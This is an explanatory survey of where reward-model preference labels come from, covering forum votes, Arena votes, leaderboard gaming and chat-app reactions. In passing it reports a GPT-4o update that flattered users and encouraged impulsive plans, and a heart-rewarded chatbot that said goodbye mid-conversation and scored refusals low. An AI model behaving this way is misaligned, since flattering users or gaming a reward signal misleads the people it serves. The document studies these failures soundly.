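The researchers kept stories with at least 50 words, at most 2,048 tokens, and at least 10 upvotes. They paired stories written for the same prompt if the gap in upvotes was at least 25% of the winner's total, so a story with 10 upvotes could lose only to one with 14 or more. They also applied the timing rule. The chosen story was still the longer one in 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers sorted the pairs into 100 groups by difference in length and removed pairs until the distribution was symmetrical. This meant that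 a preference for length alone would be right only half the time. It left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards.

To check the filters, they trained one-billion-parameter Llama models on less carefully selected pairs and tested them on the filtered test set. Without the timing rule, accuracy levelled off at about 65%, despite 395,000 training pairs. With the timing rule but without length balancing, it levelled off at about 70% on 1.03 million pairs, and the model usually scored the longer story higher. The model trained on the fully filtered pairs was more accurate than either, though it used far less data.

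Part of this advantage comes from the test's design, because every test pair also follows the timing rule and the length balance. A model trained without them learns habits that lower its test score. For example, if early stories share certain features, a model trained on unfiltered pairs learns to favor them, but in the test the earlier story always loses. The experiment shows that the filters change what a reward model learns, but it can't show by itself that the filtered labels are closer to what readers like.

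Larger models did better. The table compares reward models trained on LitBench with judge models that had no such training.

| Model | Agreement with Reddit votes |
|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Bradley–Terry reward model | 78% |
| Best reward model that outputs a letter, A or B | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 58% |

The clearest comparison is between Llama 8B models of the same size, where training on forum votes raised agreement from 58% to 78%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best judge tested in 2025, and newer judges may have narrowed the gap. Having a trained reward model write out its reasoning before choosing lowered agreement to 72%, although it had helped Lee and colleagues' judges. Fein and colleagues also read 50 pairs themselves and found that winning stories often had an unexpected twist or a good joke, while many losing ones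 were dry or confusing. Grammatical errors did not generally distinguish winners from losers.

The researchers also had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used the Llama 8B reward model to select the best and worst of each set. Crowdworkers in the United States and Britain compared the two stories, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. They chose the story the reward model had rated best 57% of the time and the one it had rated worst 41% of the time, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

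So some of what the model learned from Reddit carries over to model-written text and to readers who are not Reddit voters. But the effect is modest, given that the two stories were the extremes out of 64 and should have been the easiest to tell apart. The 57% isn't directly comparable with the 78%, because individual readers disagree more than vote totals suggest.

### Different communities, different preferences

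SHP's creators found that a model trained on one subreddit did poorly on an unrelated one. Differences in topic explain part of this, but communities can also disagree about the same answer. Suppose 80% of one subreddit's members prefer answer A to answer B, and 80% of another's prefer B. A Bradley–Terry model trained on equal numbers of labels from both would give A and B the same score, which fits neither group. If the model were also given each label's subreddit, it could learn to score A about 1.4 higher than B for the first subreddit and about 1.4 lower for the second.

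*COMPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) tried this by putting the subreddit's name in front of each prompt, so that one model serves all the communities and uses the name to identify whose preferences apply. Its dataset, ComPRed, has 1.37 million training pairs from 187 subreddits about science, finance, history, politics, and gender and sexuality. Each pair follows the timing rule, the winner has at least twice the loser's score, and no more than five pairs come from any one thread.

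Giving reward models the subreddit's name helped very little. Accuracy rose from 63.4% to 64.2% on politics and from 63.3% to 64.5% on gender and sexuality, and hardly changed on science. The effect on policies was larger. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B using DPO, with and without the names, and asked GPT-4 which answer would get more upvotes in the subreddit. The model trained with names won 55% of comparisons on gender and sexuality, 60% on politics and 62% on history. When the researchers gave it the name of a random other subreddit from the same group, its answers won only 41% to 48% of the time against those it gave with the right name. SFT with the names made almost no difference, so the model learned to use them mainly from the contrast between chosen and rejected comments.

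Human evaluators preferred the version with names by 46.5% to 37.1%, and by 50.6% to 27.6% for r/Conservative. The results for history were mixed, unlike GPT-4's verdicts. The evaluators were often not members of the subreddits. The researchers asked newcomers to browse for five to ten minutes and then predict what members would upvote, so the evaluation partly measures how well the answers fit an outsider's idea of the community.

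The subreddit name was most useful when the prompt did not already reveal where it came from. A question about string theory tells a model a lot about its likely readers, but a question about immigration could come from communities with opposite views. Kumar and colleagues warn that training towards a community's taste could reinforce echo chambers. Vote totals also hide disagreement within a subreddit, so this model may serve a member with minority views no better than a general one would.

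### Access to forum data, and who writes it now

These datasets date from when researchers could copy Reddit fairly freely. SHP was scraped under the site's general terms, without a separate agreement. Kumar and colleagues used a copy that the archive Pushshift had made by April 2023. They describe it as the last licensed public Reddit dataset, because Pushshift's service has since closed to such use. Fein and colleagues asked Reddit whether its terms allowed their release but had no answer when they submitted their paper. For their test set, they published only story identifiers and code to download the text from Reddit, so the set will shrink if writers delete their stories.

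Reddit now sells access to its archive, and signed licensing deals with Google and OpenAI in 2024. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic, alleging that the company had scraped the site without permission to train its models, and in October 2025 it sued the search company Perplexity and three data-scraping firms. Researchers can still collect comments. For *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) gathered 14.68 million through Reddit's official interface. But permission to download comments for a study doesn't necessarily allow a company to train a commercial reward model on them.

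The supply of new votes is also shrinking on some forums. Stack Exchange's largest site, the programming forum Stack Overflow, has received far fewer questions since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Its older votes remain available, but many are for answers about software that has since changed, so a highly voted answer from 2015 may now be wrong.

The text that remains is less certain to be human writing. In December 2022 Stack Overflow banned answers written with ChatGPT, but enforcing the ban depends on recognising them. In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, one of SHP's 18 subreddits, disclosed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there. Votes on such comments are still human preferences, but developers can't tell which comments are AI-written. A reward model trained on pairs of one human comment and one AI-written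 comment could learn to recognise which is which, much as it can learn to recognise deliberate edits.

AI search may also change which comments people see. Goyal and colleagues ran 10,000 queries three times each through Reddit Answers, which combines comments from across the site into one response. The tool strongly favoured comments that were already prominent and was less likely to pick accounts of personal experience. If readers follow its links and vote, the prominent comments will gain even more votes.

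Restricting the data to older posts avoids most of these problems. SHP and LitBench's training set contain only posts from before 2023. LitBench's test stories are more recent, and the paper describes no filter for AI-written stories, so some of the human preferences in the test set may involve them.

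## Votes and reactions on model answers

In an arena vote, a user compares two anonymous answers to their own prompt. Arena picks the two models at random and names them only after the user chooses an answer or declares a tie.

Voting between two model answers avoids several distortions in forum votes. Both answers respond to the same prompt and appear together, so neither collects votes for longer or sits higher on the page, and the voter can't see how anyone else voted. The voter compares the answers directly, so a developer doesn't have to infer a comparison from two separate totals. Because language models wrote both answers, the votes also avoid the mismatch that comes with human-written forum posts.

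Arena votes are weaker evidence than Reddit scores in that one careless voter can decide a label. A Reddit comment's score adds up the reactions of many readers, but a pair of arena answers normally gets a single vote, because the next user brings a different prompt.

Arena also doesn't choose its voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) describes a user base that leans towards software developers. It cites a count of one public set of 33,000 conversations, which had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The mix of languages has also changed, with non-English prompts rising from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

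Voters have no guidelines and don't have to check facts. Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data and so competes with free votes, examined 500 votes. Its examples show that a confident false answer can win, including one that contained an invented line from *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI also disagreed with 52% of the votes, but that figure is doubtful because random votes would produce about as much disagreement, and judge models agree with arena voters well above chance.

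### How much of the data is public

Arena reported more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations by the end of June 2026, up from about three million votes in April 2025. The 2026 figures cover the whole platform, which also compares images, video and code. Most conversations evidently end without a vote, so voters are self-selected.

Only a small part of this data is available to outside researchers. One public dataset has 106,000 votes from June to August 2024, along with the conversations. Hugging Face's *LMArena* page lists another, arena-human-preference-140k. Arena has also released nearly two million older votes, but about 90% of the public records that Singh and colleagues collected contain only the names of the two models, the winner and a few tags. Such records are enough to rank models but not to train a reward model, which needs the text of the conversations.

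Companies whose models take part get more data. A company that serves its own model sees every prompt Arena sends to it, and under the policy in force during the study, developers could request 20% of the data from their models' battles, including votes. Arena now also sells AI companies detailed analyses of how their models perform with its users. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that this service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026.

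### A reward model that votes

In July 2026 Arena launched AutoEval, which can give a new model a provisional score in less than an hour, before enough people have voted on it. It uses a reward model that Arena trained on millions of votes. The system samples real prompts from the site, each with an existing answer from another model, and the new model answers the same prompts. The reward model scores both answers and converts the difference into a probability that the new model would win. Arena then combines these artificial votes with the human votes on other models and calculates the ranking in the usual way, with a Bradley–Terry model.

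Arena says its text reward model predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than judge models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. To test the rankings, the company trained a version on data up to the end of April 2026 and scored every model released later. The rank correlation with the human leaderboard was above 0.98. When two models were more than 10 points apart, AutoEval picked the right one over 90% of the time. This is a demanding test because a 10-point lead means winning only about 51.4% of votes.

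AutoEval's votes are synthetic labels from a judge model trained on a community's preferences. Arena says this judge is hard to keep up to date because users' expectations change, the differences between leading models become subtler, and a tie can mean either two good answers or two bad ones.

A ranking of models can be almost perfect even when many of the individual labels are wrong, because it averages over thousands of comparisons. But training a policy depends on the individual labels.

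### Which reward models train good policies

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They used each of nine popular reward models to train a separate copy of the same policy, Llama 3.1 8B. The training set had 8,000 prompts, 7,000 of them from Arena and the rest from maths and knowledge tests. Llama generated 16 answers to each prompt, and each reward model scored them all. The answer it scored highest became the chosen answer, and the rejected answer came from a randomly drawn place in its ranking. The draw was the same for all nine reward models. The researchers then ran DPO on each set of pairs, so the nine policies differed only in which reward model had ranked the answers.

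For six days in September 2024, Arena's users compared the nine policies with one another and with three unmodified Llama models. They cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which.

The table shows the resulting scores alongside two measures taken before training, both from the companion article, *Preference Proxy Evaluations*. Accuracy is how often the reward model's preferences matched individual arena votes on hard prompts. Rank correlation is how closely its ranking of 20 well-known models matched the voters' ranking on the same prompts.

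| Reward model used for training | Arena score of the policy | Accuracy | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 1216 | 66.6% | 0.93 |
| Athene 8B | 1209 | 64.6% | 0.91 |
| InternLM2 7B | 1204 | 62.1% | 0.76 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 1200 | 59.1% | 0.69 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 1189 | 60.6% | 0.89 |
| None (original Llama 3.1 8B) | 1178 | – | – |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 1176 | 62.4% | 0.88 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 1173 | 56.6% | 0.95 |
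| InternLM2 20B | 1173 | 61.0% | 0.76 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1172 | 59.3% | 0.86 |

Of the nine reward models, Skywork Gemma 27B was the best at ranking models and the worst at predicting individual votes, and the policy trained with it did slightly worse than the original Llama. Across all nine, accuracy on individual votes was the best predictor of the policy's final score, while rank correlation had almost no predictive value. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the final score. Since the researchers picked reward models that already did well on RewardBench, this suggests that the benchmark no longer distinguished among strong models, not that a high score is harmful in general.

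A reward model's accuracy at telling right answers from wrong ones on tests with known solutions also predicted the outcome, and maths was the most useful subject. Results in the model's weakest categories were more informative than its average. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy in training can exploit any area where the reward model is poor.

The best overall correlation the researchers report is 0.77. With only nine data points, the true value could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 0.95, and they tried many combinations of measures and categories, some of which would do well by luck. They used only one base model and only DPO. Several of them had helped build the two Athene models that came first, although the voters couldn't have known that.

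### Length, formatting and tone

Always choosing the longer answer matches the voters' choice on 59.8% of the hard prompts in the companion article, a higher rate than three of the nine reward models in the table.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that started the site, introduced a correction called style control. It adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(\theta_A-\theta_B+\gamma_1 z_1+\dots+\gamma_4 z_4\big)$$

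Here $\theta$ is a model's strength, and each $z$ is the difference between the two answers in one feature (length, headers, bold text or lists). The difference is relative to the two answers' total, so 40 words against 20 counts for much more than 520 against 500. Fitting the formula to the votes estimates the strengths and the weights $\gamma$ together, and the leaderboard ranks models by strength alone.

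Length had a weight of 0.249, and the three kinds of formatting had weights between 0.019 and 0.031. If two models are equally strong and one answer is longer by one standard deviation of the length difference, the longer answer should win about 56% of the time. The effect on a single vote is small, but a model that always writes long answers has this advantage in every comparison. With style control, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

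Like other corrections for length, style control can penalize real quality, for example when a model works through a problem step by step. LMSYS acknowledges this and planned randomized trials to separate the effects of style and quality. Style control also adjusts only the leaderboard, not the votes, so a developer who trains a reward model on the votes has to correct for length separately.

Arena later had Gemini 2.0 Flash classify answers by tone and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of comparisons. Very negative answers also narrowly beat neutral ones, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival voting platform that corrects for loading time as well as length and formatting.

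### When developers optimise for votes

Developers can raise a model's arena score without training on any votes by submitting many versions and publishing the best, which is best-of-N selection applied to whole models. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. Part of the benefit is luck. If 27 equally good versions each had a score accurate to within 20 points, the highest would overstate that version's true score by about 20 points on average.

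Singh and colleagues submitted two entries to the leaderboard for each of two models of their own. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, a difference well within the margin of error, and two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. Most of the lead researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Arena disputed the size of the effect. It calculated that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and that this gain disappears as new votes arrive after release. It also argued that the purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best version. Still, if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena planned to mark the model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. The argument about luck seems right, but new votes can't correct for a version that wins because it suits voters' taste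 for length or cheerfulness, since the new voters share that taste.

Training on arena data is more direct. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of a seven-billion-parameter model on the same number of examples, varying only the share from arena battles. They compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts from the arena site, using GPT-4o as the judge.

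| Share of arena data | Wins on Arena-Hard | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge slightly declined. Arena fairly objected that no person voted in this experiment, so it can't show a gain on the real leaderboard. The model also imitated text from arena battles and never learned from the votes, so the result concerns familiarity with the prompts and answers more than voters' preferences. Familiarity is useful because the prompts repeat. About 20% of the prompts Cohere's models received were duplicates or near-duplicates, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

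Access to this data was uneven. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%.

Llama 4 is an example of tuning a model for voters. Meta made one of the 27 versions public, and it entered the leaderboard in second place, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which does not name the company. This was an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, different from the downloadable one. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model for human preference. Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and tightened its rules. According to Surge AI, the experimental version answered "what time is it?" with bullet points, bold text and emojis but did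 not give the time. It was one of the models that did worse when Arena corrected for emojis and tone.

People can also rig the votes. Anyone who can recognise a model can vote for it every time, and asking a model who made it is often enough to identify it. Singh and colleagues ran a program that asked this about 150 times a day for roughly three months and identified 64 unreleased models. They voted for ties to avoid affecting the scores. Arena discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, but this doesn't stop someone who recognises a model by its style. Voting platforms can also block automated traffic, limit how often one person votes, and look for voters whose choices differ improbably from everyone else's. A few hundred false votes are a tiny share of 82 million, but they could shift the score of a newly added model.

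### Reactions inside chat apps

Chat apps collect a simpler signal, such as a thumbs-up or a heart on a single answer. This isn't a preference pair, because the user never sees an alternative.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict the probability that a user of Meta's AI chatbot would give an answer a heart, or "love reaction". Users left hearts on about 0.1% of messages. The team chose this signal partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later, though this is only a correlation. They trained the model on a million answers, a tenth of them with hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests.

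The researchers then trained Llama 3 70B with three rewards at once. The helpfulness and safety rewards, both based on annotators' labels, had weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the weight on hearts varied. They tested the resulting policies on live users, with at least a million prompts per policy.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
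| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that the 28% increase means about 28 more per 100,000 messages. The smaller increase could be anywhere between 1% and 19%. Answers became more cheerful but not longer. The team had checked beforehand that the reward model did not favour length.

People often leave a heart when they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to have one. The reward model learned this association, and the policy learned to say goodbye more often. At the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn while the user was still typing. Both policies trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Comparing two answers to the same prompt would have made this mistake less likely, because both answers come at the same point in the conversation.

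The heart model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, since people rarely reward a chatbot for refusing their requests. Removing unsafe examples from its training data helped only slightly, so the team relied on the separate safety reward, but safety scores still fell. Policies trained on arena votes have also become less safe in controlled experiments.

OpenAI had a more public failure with a similar signal. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said in early May that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. It believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened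 the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish a test that isolated the effect of the ratings.

Before the launch, some expert testers, who were considering more than whether they liked an answer, said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But a small live test suggested that users liked the update, and the checks OpenAI used to decide on the release included no specific test for sycophancy.

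## Experiments that hold the training fixed and change the labels

Few experiments isolate the effect of a label source by changing only who ranks the answers. Most compare whole datasets, which also differ in size, subject and who wrote the text.

### One model and 14 datasets

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared an unusually broad range of preference datasets, including forum votes and arena votes. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model that the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama 2, and ran DPO separately on each of 14 datasets. They tested each resulting policy on 11 benchmarks covering factuality, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following, and averaged the scores with equal weight for each of these six categories. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the results may not hold for today's much stronger models.

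| Training data | Source of the ranking | Pairs | Coding | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 45.1 | 91.8 | 56.8 |
| SHP-2 | Reddit and Stack Exchange votes | 500,000 | 40.3 | 90.4 | 56.9 |
| Stack Exchange | Forum votes | 500,000 | 39.6 | 92.6 | 57.8 |
| Arena, 2023 | Arena votes | 20,465 | 45.9 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Arena, 2024 | Arena votes | 34,269 | 37.7 | 58.1 | 51.5 |
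| Anthropic (HH-RLHF) | Hired annotators | 158,530 | 43.6 | 93.1 | 58.1 |
| Nectar | GPT-4 | 180,099 | 43.2 | 93.1 | 59.2 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 45.9 | 91.9 | 61.0 |

The two datasets labeled by GPT-4 did best. UltraFeedback raised the average by 4.2 points, mostly through gains in truthfulness and instruction following. No dataset changed the factuality score by as much as one point, which suggests that preference training teaches a model few new facts.

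Forum votes barely changed the average because gains and losses offset each other. Stack Exchange votes raised truthfulness from 56.6 to 67.4 and lowered coding from 45.1 to 39.6, even though the network's largest site is about programming. A sample of Nectar, whose answers come from models, also lowered coding, to 39.0, so the human-written answers on Stack Exchange may not be the cause. A coding problem counts as solved if any of ten attempts passes the tests, so a policy whose attempts have become more alike may score lower even if a typical attempt is no worse.

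Training on Arena votes lowered the safety score most. This score combines tests of whether the model writes hateful text and whether it refuses unsafe requests without also refusing harmless ones that resemble them. Ivison and colleagues suggest that Arena's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. The prompts may also matter. When the researchers trained on separate parts of UltraFeedback, safety fell furthest, to 87.5, with the prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4 had ranked those answers, so voters' preferences can't explain that drop.

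Arena votes worked fairly well outside safety. Across the other five categories, the policy trained on the 2023 votes averages 52.2, compared with 49.8 for the starting model and 51.1 for the policy trained on Anthropic's human labels. The policy trained on Nectar averages 52.5, but Nectar has almost nine times as many pairs. The 2024 votes were less useful, with an average of 50.2, mainly because the coding score fell. A developer could therefore benefit from arena votes but would need another source of labels for safety, as Meta's team did when it trained on hearts.

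Ivison and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with PPO. They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs, the size of UltraFeedback, and used the same pairs for both methods.

| Training data | Average with DPO | Average with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, 2023 (20,465 pairs) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Stack Exchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Anthropic | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

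The datasets rank in the same order with DPO and PPO, but PPO reversed some of the losses. After training on arena votes, safety was 79.4 with PPO and 67.3 with DPO, though still 12 points below the starting model. After training on Stack Exchange votes, coding was 46.4 with PPO and 42.4 with DPO, which put it slightly above the starting model. Unsuitable text in the pairs probably does less harm with PPO because the policy trains on its own answers. Truthfulness, however, was 2.5 points lower on average with PPO than with DPO.

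### What else differed between the datasets

The smaller samples also show that the apparent benefit of forum votes depended on having a large number of pairs. Truthfulness was 67.4 with 500,000 Stack Exchange pairs but 56.2 with 60,908, slightly below the starting model. UltraFeedback's lead grew when the other datasets shrank, so size can't explain that lead.

To test whether the answers explain UltraFeedback's lead, Ivison and colleagues divided the 17 models that generated them into strong, middling and weak groups and trained on 10,000 pairs from each. The average scores were 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, so the strength of the models made little difference. Scores varied more between subsets with different prompts, from 56.7 to 58.9, though these subsets also differed in size. The researchers conclude that GPT-4's choice of winners matters more than the quality of the answers. The experiment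 doesn't quite show this, because GPT-4 ranked the answers in every subset.

One comparison came closer to isolating the labels by building UltraFeedback's pairs in two ways. Ranking the answers by GPT-4's single overall score gave an average of 60.3, and ranking them by the mean of its separate scores for qualities such as honesty gave 61.0. This refinement is useful, but both sets of labels come from GPT-4.

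The benchmarks also favour GPT-4's labels to some extent. GPT-4 is the judge in two of the three instruction-following tests, and classifiers built on GPT models grade truthfulness. About 85% of UltraFeedback's gain comes from instruction following and truthfulness. In the other four categories, the average rises only from 60.0 to 61.0. HelpSteer, a human-rated dataset with 9,270 pairs, reaches 60.6 on the same four.

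Ivison and colleagues saw a sign of this overlap when they weakened PPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model. The policy's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 kept rising while its maths got worse. They attribute the rise to the match between a reward model trained on GPT-4's preferences and a benchmark that GPT-4 judges. UltraFeedback also had a small advantage because they chose their training settings in trial runs on it and on Anthropic's data.

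Adding more kinds of labels didn't help the policy either. The researchers trained a reward model on UltraFeedback together with five other datasets, including Anthropic's human labels and Stack Exchange votes. Its RewardBench score was 79.8, against 61.0 for the same model trained on UltraFeedback alone. But the policy trained with it averaged 61.6, slightly below the 62.2 with UltraFeedback alone.

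### The same answers with different labels

Two of the 14 datasets come close to a fair test of human against model labels. For *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) had both crowdworkers and GPT-4 rank answers written by a single model. In Ivison and colleagues' comparison, the policy trained on the human labels averaged 56.2 and the one trained on GPT-4's labels averaged 56.9, but the GPT-4 set had twice as many pairs (19,465 against 9,686). Both policies scored within 0.6 points of the starting model, so there was hardly any effect to compare.

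Dubois and colleagues found a larger difference in the opposite direction. They took an SFT model based on LLaMA 7B, sampled pairs of answers to 10,000 instructions, and used PPO to train one policy on crowdworkers' labels and another on GPT-4's. Crowdworkers then compared each policy's answers to 805 instructions with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The policy trained on human labels won 55% of the time, the one trained on GPT-4's labels 50%, and the SFT model 44%. The 5-point gap between the two policies is about twice its standard error.

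GPT-4's labels were not obviously worse than the crowdworkers' labels. They matched the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another crowdworker's labels. GPT-4 was also far more consistent. Its labels differed from the majority of its own repeated labels only 10% of the time, while the equivalent figure for people was 35%. This fits the rule of thumb that model labels have little noise but more bias than human labels.

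The evaluation may explain part of the gap, since the same pool of crowdworkers supplied the training labels and judged the policies. This favors human labels in the same way that AlpacaEval favors GPT-4's labels. In both studies, the labels that did better came from the same kind of judge that was used in part of the evaluation.

In a cleaner test, Lee and colleagues took pairs of model-written answers that people had already labelled and had the large version of Google's PaLM 2 label them too. For each set of labels, they trained a reward model and then a policy. Human evaluators compared the two policies, both much smaller than the PaLM 2 model. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, so the researchers also estimated the results for summaries of equal length.

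| Comparison | Win rate | At equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: human labels against SFT | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: judge labels against SFT | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: judge labels against human labels | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: human labels against SFT | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: judge labels against SFT | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: judge labels against human labels | 52% | 50% |

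The two sources of labels were practically tied on both tasks, though length accounted for about half of each policy's advantage in summarisation. Judge labels were clearly better only for harmlessness, where they stayed ahead after correcting for length (91% of answers were harmless, against 78%).

The test has a small flaw because the researchers relied partly on a language model's verdicts to decide which version of each policy to keep. Those verdicts could have favoured the policy that learned from a language model. The researchers also noticed differences that the win rates don't capture. The policy trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details in its summaries, while the one trained on judge labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences. A follow-up with 70 examples was too small to show whether these differences were real.

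The tie is surprising because the reward models trained on human labels were more accurate. They predicted new human labels correctly 79.3% of the time for summaries and 76.0% for helpfulness, compared with 74.2% and 67.8% for those trained on judge labels. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on individual votes was the best predictor of a policy's success. The two findings are compatible if part of the accuracy in Lee and colleagues' test came from learning the habits of particular annotators, which would help a reward model predict more of their labels but would not help a policy write answers that other people prefer.

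Lee and colleagues also tried the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which uses Reddit votes as labels. They report, without figures, that neither the original votes nor a judge's labels on the same pairs produced a policy meaningfully better than the SFT model after correction for length. If both kinds of label failed on the same comments, the votes were probably not the main problem. The human-written comments are a more likely cause, which would also help explain why SHP-2 did so little for Ivison and colleagues' model.

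### Whether the gain comes from the labels or from a stronger model

A judge model much stronger than the policy could help more directly, by writing answers for the policy to imitate. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) suspected that many reported gains from judge labels came from skipping this step. Popular SFT datasets at the time contained answers from GPT-3.5, while the preference labels came from the stronger GPT-4, so the preference stage might have been the first time the policy learned anything from GPT-4.

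The experiment compared two training procedures on a fixed set of ShareGPT prompts, using several base models. The usual procedure fine-tuned each model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then applied DPO to pairs of answers to the remaining prompts, ranked by GPT-4. The alternative fine-tuned each model on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts, with no preference training.

In the usual procedure, DPO raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points for most base models, but imitating GPT-4 did as well or better for every one of them. When GPT-4 also wrote the answers for the imitation stage of the usual procedure, DPO added little or nothing. Results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

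The evaluation should have favoured preference training, because the model that ranked the pairs also graded the policies, using the same instructions. Sharma and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simulated choice among 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers are typically better than 80% of them, and the student's are better than 40%. Ranking the student's answers can only promote the best of what it already produces, so if none of those answers are excellent, imitating the teacher improves the student more.

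The evidence is mixed on how far this weakens the other results. UltraFeedback contains many answers from models stronger than Tülu 2, so Ivison and colleagues' policy could have gained partly by moving towards those models' writing. However, the pairs written by weak models worked as well as those written by strong ones, although all three groups gave small gains. Lee and colleagues' policy with a judge of its own size also did almost as well as the one with the large judge. People preferred its summaries to the SFT model's 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy with the large judge.

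Sharma and colleagues limit their claim to feedback from models. People may not put much effort into writing thousands of good answers, so rankings from voters and hired annotators can convey preferences that no available human-written answer satisfies. A strong language model can readily produce that many good answers, and generating one may even cost less than having the model read and compare two.

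Their study also shows why results from different base models are hard to compare. They trained Llama 7B on preference pairs made from Mistral 7B's answers, and Mistral 7B on pairs made from Llama 7B's. Swapping the pairs changed each policy's win rate by 2.6 points, while the difference between the two base models was more than 20 points with either set of pairs.

### More recent comparisons

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, repeated the comparison of datasets with newer models. They ran DPO with the same settings on five public datasets, none of which consists of votes, and tested the policies on 14 benchmarks. The benchmarks have known answers or tests a program can run, so no judge model affects the scores. The table shows the averages for two of the eight starting models. It also includes UltraMix, a dataset the researchers assembled from the other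 five.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix, first version | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| UltraMix, final version | 56.0 | 62.1 |

UltraFeedback ranks third of the original five here, with gains of only 1.3 points for Llama and 1.8 for Qwen. That is close to the one-point gain in Ivison and colleagues' results when truthfulness and instruction following are excluded. Much of UltraFeedback's earlier advantage seems to have come from qualities that only another model graded. Some of those qualities matter, since people also care about how a chatbot answers, but these scores don't show how much.

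The researchers also checked the labels with a separate eight-billion-parameter reward model. In four of the five datasets, it scored the chosen answer higher than the rejected one in only 70–80% of pairs. Agreement was higher for Code-Preference-Pairs, probably because a missing feature or a syntax error is easy to spot. A second reward model led to similar conclusions.

Many of the disputed pairs are probably near-ties, so 20–30% disagreement does not imply that 20–30% of the labels are mistakes. Reward models also disagree with people about that often. HelpSteer, whose labels come from people, has especially many pairs in which the two answers get similar scores.

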